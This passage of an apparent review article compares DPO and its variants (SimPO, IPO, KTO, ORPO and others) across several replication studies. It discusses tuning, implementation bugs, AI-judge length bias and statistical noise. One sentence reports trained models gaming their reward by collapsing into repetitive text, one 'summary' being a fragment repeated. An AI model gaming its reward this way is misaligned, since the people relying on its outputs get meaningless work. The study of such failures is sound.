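| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 | – | – |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

IPO, KTO and ORPO scored below DPO in every setup. Meng and colleagues remark that many DPO variants show no advantage over the original. They had no stake in how those methods ranked against DPO, so this part of the table is fairly credible. SimPO's own lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points needs independent confirmation.

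That lead came from length normalisation, as the last two rows show. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO, and its outputs became long and repetitive. Dividing by length does not follow from any optimality argument, yet it mattered more than the differences between the theoretically motivated losses.

### Eight losses under one protocol

The most careful replication is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraChat and then on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates each. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on 52,864 pairs of maths solutions and tested them on six benchmarks with checkable answers, so they didn't need a model as the judge. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days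 in total.

Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each score toward its own goal. The pointwise methods include APO-Zero and ASFT, which uses the same log-odds as ORPO but scores the two responses separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(o_w) - \log\sigma(-o_l)$$

This formula and the experiments leave out ASFT's original SFT term. The table shows each method at its best settings.

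| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
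| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. In the most similar setup that Meng and colleagues tested, which used the same two datasets and the previous version of Llama, SimPO led by 3.8 and 7.5 points. Every method's gain over SFT alone is much larger than these differences.

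Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". The maths results support this, but the 8B chat results are less clear. IPO, SimPO and ORPO all scored above DPO on both benchmarks, though by amounts that could be noise. Before the correction for length, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.6% against DPO's 23.7%, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, which is less likely to be noise.

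However, ORPO's lead depended heavily on its best configuration. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best length-corrected scores, ORPO got 25.7, DPO 26.2, SimPO 27.0 and IPO 27.1. They also tried only one learning rate for SimPO at this size, so its best score may be an underestimate. The safest reading is that the four pairwise losses are too close to rank.

The claimed advantage of ORPO's single-stage design did not replicate. In a separate experiment on the 8B model, ORPO scored 14.8 when it trained the pretrained model directly and 24.1 when it followed a separate SFT stage. DPO scored 23.4. Meng and colleagues also got better results from ORPO when they started from an SFT model.

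DPO's best β at 8B was 0.003. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, the exact optimum at that β would multiply the reference model's odds of producing the preferred response over the other by more than $10^{58}$. A single pass over the data surely stopped far short of that optimum.

### Why pairwise losses did better

At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. On average, the pairwise group led by 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B. The two groups were much closer on the 3B model and the 7B maths model, and nearly all the methods tied on a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts.

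A p-value of this kind can't show that the pairwise form is the cause, since the groups might differ in other ways. Comparisons that change only the form of the loss are more convincing. ORPO, which is pairwise, did 7.4 points better on AlpacaEval 2 than ASFT, which uses the same score in a pointwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two scores from other papers, AlphaPO and forward-KL f-DPO, each in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On the 14B maths model, the pairwise versions led by 2.4 and 0.9 points. Replacing log-ratios with log-odds had no consistent effect.

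Their explanation is that a pointwise loss makes the model use some of its limited capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, which leaves less for pairs that it still ranks wrongly. Adding the same number to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged (the invariance in Lemma 1 of the DPO paper), but it changes a pointwise loss. Suppose the winner has a score of 3 and the loser has 1. The model already ranks them correctly, but ASFT's loss is 1.36. Lowering both scores by 2 reduces the loss to 0.63 without changing the gap.

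This predicts a gap only at intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks the model has capacity for both jobs, and on very hard ones it does neither well. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea by training tiny networks to rank pairs of numbers. Without a bias toward certain prompts, all the losses did equally well. When they raised both scores for half of the prompts, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but not in those with one unit or more than four.

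The toy experiment works as predicted, but the account is harder to test on language models because nobody measured difficulty in advance. The setups labeled "intermediate" were the ones where a gap appeared. The tuned settings also raise a doubt, because NCA and Cal-DPO did best on the 8B model at β = 0.0003. At that value, with log-ratios in the low hundreds or less, both losses push the winner up and the loser down with nearly equal force, much as a pairwise loss does. The incentive to shift both scores is then weak and may not explain a gap of 3.6 points.

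The same tuned settings put Cal-DPO's theoretical target out of reach, so its theorem no longer describes the result. At β = 0.0003, the target log-ratio for a preferred response is 1,667. A 400-token response could reach it only if its tokens had an average probability below about 1.5% under the reference policy.

### A large benchmark with online DPO

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After consulting the researchers who proposed the methods, they varied each algorithm's learning rate, KL weight and one method-specific setting. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model's responses with those of its SFT starting point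 on 200 prompts.

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |

GRPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning methods that need a reward model. Spangher and colleagues name IPO and DPO among their consistent top performers. That is fair for DPO, but IPO barely beat the starting model on the second task. Its 18-point deficit there is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. EXO, which in theory should approximate the RLHF policy more closely, did no better than SFT on either task.

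DPO's result comes from an online version that collected new preferences during training. It therefore isn't evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset, for which the coverage requirements are stricter. The implementation must also have departed from the published loss in some way, because DPO's best setting for summaries was β = 0, at which that loss is constant and can't train anything.

The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better in every comparison would score 70%, and a true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to 4. With 200 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and large ones may understate the true difference.

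GRPO's 75% is above the ceiling for a judge with random errors. The excess could be luck, or the judge may share some of the reward model's biases. Spangher and colleagues report that some models earned high rewards by collapsing into repetitive text, including one printed "summary" that is the fragment "increa" repeated.

### Twenty variants with five seeds each

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 DPO variants by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on preference pairs made from the GSM8K maths problems. Each variant ran with five random seeds. These are some of the results on the 1,319 test problems.

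| Variant | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9% | 2.1 | +1.1 | 0.44 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
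| EXO | 47.5% | 2.9 | −2.2 | 0.21 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

None of the variants significantly beat DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Nineteen comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if all the methods were equal, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by 19 and requires a p-value below 0.0026.

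ORPO's 4.1-point lead has a standard error of about 1.05 points, so the lead is 3.9 standard errors. That would easily pass the test if there were many runs. But with only five per method, the estimate of the spread is itself unreliable, so a lead has to be roughly 6 standard errors, or 6.3 points, to pass. Taken alone, ORPO's result is compatible with a true advantage of about 1 to 7 points.

The same holds for the other variants. If its scores vary as much as DPO's did, a variant with a true advantage of 6 points over DPO would pass the test only about half the time. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, but the standard deviations in the table are too large for that. The study can rule out very large improvements over DPO, but not gains of 2 to 4 points, which many papers would present as a success on a benchmark like this.

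Because of a software bug, the random seed didn't reach the component that shuffles the data, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses for all five seeds. Identical training should give identical answers, but every variant's accuracy varied across seeds, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure. Li fixed the bug and reran five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, which is modest evidence for a real difference on this task.

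### SimPO's last place and its recovery

SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. The preferred response meets the margin when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β. At β = 2 and γ = 1, its tokens must be, on average, about 1.6 times as likely as those of the rejected response. At Li's settings, they must be 148 times as likely, so the loss still pushes hard to widen the gap in pairs the model already ranks correctly.

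With the same settings, SimPO came first on the 7B model. Li trained that model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The 1.5B column below comes from the corrected reruns. Strict GSM8K scoring requires the answer in a set format, while lenient scoring accepts other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
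| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Li interprets this as a reversal caused by scale. The similar results from LoRA and full training at 3 billion parameters support that interpretation. But SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is only about 1.4 standard errors, and it disappears under lenient scoring, where SimPO falls to fourth of five. Much of the reversal therefore seems to come from how answers are formatted. Formatting distorts the 3B comparison even more, since the untrained 3B model got 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with lenient scoring.

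The differences were also confined to the task the models trained on. At 1.5B, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K. It was 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and 0.5 on average across three tests of general reasoning.

### Theorem, claim and result for each method

The table below sets the theoretical results beside the reported gains. The four columns on the right show each method's score minus DPO's, in percentage points. From left to right, they come from Meng and colleagues' four chat setups, Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model on AlpacaEval 2, Spangher and colleagues' two tasks, and Li's 1.5B model. A dash marks a missing figure.

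| Method | Theoretical result | Authors' reported gain | Chat, 7–8B (2024) | Chat, 8B (2026) | Online, 2B (2025) | Maths, 1.5B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Unique optimum if the data covers every response | Small problems only, no language model | −3.3 to −6.5 | +1.4 | 0 and −18 | +2.6 |
| KTO | Updates favour the majority's answer | Ahead of DPO, most clearly with human judges | −2.0 to −7.2 | – | −12 and −10 | +0.7 |
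| EXO | Minimises the same KL divergence as RLHF | Ahead of DPO and PPO | – | – | −18 and −21 | −2.2 |
| NCA | At β = 1, optimum is the distribution of winners | – | – | −3.6 | – | – |
| Cal-DPO | Fixes the level of each log-ratio | Ahead of rival losses | – | −3.6 | – | +2.4 |
| SPPO | Average policy approaches an equilibrium | +4.3 over repeated DPO | – | – | – | +2.8 |
| Robust DPO | Limits the loss on nearby datasets | – | – | – | – | +1.1 |
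| SimPO | None | +3.8 to +6.4 | (own result) | +0.8 | – | −11.5 |
| ORPO | None | – | −0.4 to −11.8 | +1.4 | – | +4.1 |

IPO is the most informative row because all four studies tested it. Its results range from 18 points behind DPO to 2.6 points ahead. The theorem is the same in every study, so some other difference between the setups must explain this variation. Cal-DPO also ranges from behind DPO to ahead of it, as does ORPO, which has no theorem.

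A developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can use KTO but not DPO, but none of these comparisons tests that case.

Studies may also have used the same name for different losses. Li lists EXO as an exponentiated-gradient method, and Spangher and colleagues describe it as using an "anchor distribution", while the EXO paper defines it by the direction of the KL divergence. EXO's poor scores may therefore be evidence against particular implementations more than against the idea.

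### Smaller checks and current practice

Other results come from papers that used these methods as baselines. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models the SimPO paper also started from. In their runs, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.4 in the SimPO paper, but its lead on Arena-Hard was about the same (1.1 and 1.2 points). These results should be read with some caution, because researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune the old ones well.

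The closest to a replication of SPPO is Tsai and colleagues' lightly tuned run, which brought no improvement. In Li's runs, SPPO's training loss diverged to 84, yet the model still finished third. Gorbatovski and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison of DPO variants by Saeidi and colleagues, which used one model size and a fixed β. The fixed β is a serious limitation because tuning β on the Reddit summaries raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, far more than the differences between most tuned methods.

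Developers' choices are weaker evidence, but they support the same conclusion. Most of the recent model reports mentioned earlier describe training with DPO, years after the first papers that claimed to improve on it. The Bielik team chose DPO-Positive, which came second in Li's study and missed the corrected threshold.

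## Why were the original gains larger?

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the Llama 3 base setup of Meng and colleagues, but by only 0.8 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' test of a newer Llama model. Both methods scored higher in the second test, but DPO gained more, going from 18.2 to 26.8 while SimPO went from 22.0 to 27.7. The newer model probably accounts for part of both increases, but there is no obvious reason why it would help DPO more. Better tuning of the DPO baseline is a likelier explanation for its larger gain.

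### Unequal tuning

In earlier work, Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between methods and strongly affects scores. They warned that previous papers may have reported weak baselines because researchers underestimated the importance of tuning. Even for one method, SimPO, the best learning rate ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ across their four setups, and the best margin ranged from 0.3 to 1.6.

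The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people needed until about autumn to work out the right data and settings. Lambert's book singles out "surprisingly low learning rates". A new method tested in that period could easily have beaten a DPO baseline whose learning rate was too high.

Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for every method and also varied each method's own settings, which gave up to 12 combinations for DPO, 16 for IPO and 48 for SimPO. More attempts mean more chances of a lucky score. If all the settings were equally good and each score had a random error of about 1.5 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by 0.9 points on average, much less than SimPO's lead. SLiC, an older method, had up to 64 combinations and still scored below DPO in all four setups.

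The range of the search may have mattered more than the number of attempts. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01, although they observed that a smaller β could improve scores in one of their Mistral setups. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, DPO did best at 0.003. KTO may have been at a disadvantage because Meng and colleagues trained every method with Adam, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained KTO with RMSProp. Meng and colleagues' choice of sampling temperature for the Llama 3 base setup favoured DPO, if anything, because they picked the temperature that suited DPO and used it for all the methods.

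### Summed or averaged log-probabilities in IPO

Coding errors can distort a comparison in either direction. In the best-documented case, an error made IPO look worse than it was. The error was in a reimplementation by Hugging Face, the company behind the popular training library TRL.

TRL added IPO in a release titled *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer* and corrected it in version 0.7.11. The notes for that version, *DPO important fixes*, mention "consistent results" after the correction but don't describe the change. According to the library's later documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the IPO loss averages the log-likelihoods over a response's tokens, "unlike DPO which is summed only", so the earlier code almost certainly summed them.

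When β = 0.1, IPO's target is a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios. With summing, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by $e^5 \approx 148$. With averaging, the gap has to be 5 per token, so for two 200-token responses the total gap is 1,000, which multiplies the odds by about $10^{434}$.

The two versions can also push the same policy in opposite directions. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token in the preferred response by 0.02 and lowered that of each token in the rejected one by the same amount.

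| Tokens in each response | Summed gap | Next step with summing | Averaged gap | Next step with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | Widen the gap | 0.04 | Widen the gap |
| 125 | 5 | None | 0.04 | Widen the gap |
| 500 | 20 | Narrow the gap | 0.04 | Widen the gap |

DPO's logistic loss has no fixed target, so it would keep widening the gap in every row. A squared loss is much more sensitive to the scale of its input.

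Hugging Face's *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7-billion-parameter models at ten values of β, from 0.01 to 0.9, all with the same learning rate. For 200-token responses, summing gives total targets between 0.6 and 50, and averaging gives targets between 111 and 10,000. These ranges don't overlap, so no choice of β in the experiment could have compensated for the discrepancy. At nine of the ten values, the summed target was 5 or less, which a real run can reach quickly, and IPO would then have stopped learning from the pair.

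The correction changed the results. A January 2024 blog summary of the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues also covered Hugging Face's comparison, apparently before the fix. In that comparison, IPO came last on the OpenHermes model, and on the Zephyr model DPO was best at small β and KTO was best across the range. By March, according to Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), the results favoured IPO on Zephyr but still not on OpenHermes. Some of this change could be noise, because the scores came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions and which Meng and colleagues found did not separate methods well.

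The corrected code is further from IPO's theorem than the original was. The published loss uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens, although Hugging Face's documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper. With averaging, the uniqueness proof no longer works as written, because the normalising constant cancels only if the two responses have the same length. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) later gave a separate justification for averaging. It derives a way to make such losses independent of length, which leads to averaging the log-likelihood. Azar, the first author of the IPO paper, is a co-author.

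In a short run, averaging also leaves IPO's distinctive feature, its finite target, with little effect on the policy. At an averaged gap of 0.04, the push to widen the gap is still 99% as strong as at the start. IPO's better results after the fix are therefore weak evidence for the finite optimum that motivated the method.

Readers often can't tell which version of IPO a study used. Meng et al. and Li both print the summed formula, but their code may have computed something different. By August 2026, Hugging Face had dropped the remark about averaging from its description of IPO.

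### Seeds that changed nothing

Researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds to learn how much its score varies by chance. In preference training, the initial weights come from an existing model, so the seed mainly determines the order of the data. The bug in Li's study was in how its framework used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles with seed 0 unless it is given another seed. The framework never passed one, so every run used the same data order. In Li's main comparison, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with all three seeds.

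A reader might take three identical scores as a sign that the method was extremely stable. Here are the scores before and after Li fixed the fault.

| Method | With the fault | Three runs after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5%, 52.2%, 52.0% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3%, 53.2%, 48.9% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% |

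The order of the methods stayed the same, but IPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2. The DPO and SimPO runs with the fault had each, by luck, scored higher than all three of their replacements. Comparing a new method with the worst of these four DPO runs instead of the best would make the reported gain 3 points larger.

The variation was greater at 3 billion parameters, where DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another. Li gives the standard deviation as 2.0, but the usual estimate from a sample of two is 2.8. Li's standard deviations for three runs are also too small by nearly a fifth. Li suspects that the same fault affects other studies that train on several GPUs.

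### Length, style and the AI judge

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge on 805 questions. The judge tends to pick longer answers, so a method can raise a model's score by making its answers longer. The length-controlled score uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

This correction can reverse a ranking. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral Instruct setup, Contrastive Preference Optimization beat DPO by 3.9 points before the correction and trailed it by 3.0 points afterward. The correction also changed SimPO's lead over DPO.

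| Setup | Lead before correction | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 base | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.6 | 4.4 |

SimPO's responses were up to 26% longer than DPO's in the first three setups and slightly shorter in the fourth. As expected, the length correction reduced SimPO's lead in the first three and increased it in the fourth, and a substantial lead remained. On Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, SimPO led DPO by up to 7.5 points. Its responses there were only about 5% longer than DPO's, so length probably explains little of that lead.

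Length control doesn't correct for other features of style. Meng and colleagues show one example in which the DPO model produced a long list of bullet points and the SimPO model grouped similar advice under headings. They prefer the second answer, and many readers would agree, but a judge that is biased toward headings may also score them higher when the content is no better.

The scores can also disagree with other measures of quality. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, it ranked 25th, up from 36th before SimPO training. Users did notice an improvement, but not one large enough to match the model's 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

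Maths results diverged even more. DPO raised Llama 3 Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 40.3 but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 68.7% to 49.8%. SimPO had almost the same effect on maths. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data, the settings or a mismatched prompt format in the test could have caused the drop. A paper that reported only the chat benchmark would not show this large loss.

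### How large is the noise?

A win rate of 25% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a difference must exceed about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level. For Arena-Hard, with 500 questions, the threshold is about 5 points. Testing both models on the same questions lowers these thresholds somewhat, and variation between training runs raises them.

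Many claimed gains are smaller than that, including Constrained Preference Optimization's 1.5-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The evidence for SimPO is stronger because it won in all four setups, by an average of 5.0 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.1 points, so a lucky set of questions can't explain the lead. The advantage was probably real for the models and settings that Meng and colleagues used, so DPO's tuning is the most likely reason it later shrank.

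For smaller gains, noise and selective publication could explain most of the decline. Suppose a new loss truly improves scores by 1 point, each experiment has a standard error of 2 points, and researchers write a paper only if they measure a gain of at least 3. The published gains will then average about 4 points, while replications that are reported regardless of their results will average 1. This happens even if every experiment is careful and nobody misreports anything.

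### Weaknesses of the reimplementations

The later studies have their own problems. Li writes that each of the 20 variants ran with its published default settings, but SimPO ran with the same β as DPO, far below SimPO's recommended range. A shared β suits at most some of the methods, because β has a different meaning in each loss. In DPO it multiplies a log-ratio summed over the whole response, while in SimPO it multiplies a per-token average.

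A library's version of a method can also be simpler than the published one. TRL's standard EXO option compares two responses, while the full method uses more than two and approaches the PPO objective only with many responses. TRL's SPPO option sets the winner's win rate to 1 and the loser's to 0, whereas Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from five samples. A poor result from either option would be weak evidence against the theorem behind the full method.

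Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In Li's study, SFT and DPO tied at 34.0% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. SFT was 5.3 points ahead at 1.5 billion and DPO was 7.4 points ahead at 7 billion, so developers would have reached a different conclusion at each size if they had tested only that one.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral base setup, KTO trailed DPO by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 but led it by 16.8 on GSM8K. Li trained and tested mainly on GSM8K, where a method can gain by learning the required answer format. Li's results are therefore informative about short maths problems but much less so about open-ended conversation.

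### What a fair test needs

Every method should get the same number of trial runs, including runs with the settings its proposers recommend. If the best value of a setting is at the edge of the range tried, the range is too narrow. Researchers should choose settings using questions that are not in the final test, because otherwise the winning score includes some luck.

The code needs its own check before any comparison begins. Reproducing one published result is a good start. Calculating the loss by hand for a few pairs with responses of different lengths also helps, and would have exposed the difference between the two versions of IPO within minutes.

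Runs with different seeds should have different training losses; if they don't, the seed isn't taking effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true 2-point gain four times out of five takes about 16 runs per method. Comparing 19 variants with a baseline raises that to about 30 if the Bonferroni correction is used. The choice of questions also adds noise. For win rates near 30%, detecting a 2-point gain with the same reliability takes about 8,000 questions, ten times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has, unless comparing the methods question by question removes much of the variation.

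An AI judge should be only one of a study's measures. The study can also report response lengths alongside the raw and corrected scores, add tasks with checkable answers, and ask people to judge a sample without knowing which model wrote which response. It should cover at least two model families and several sizes, and retune the settings for each model, because the best learning rate for one may work poorly for another.
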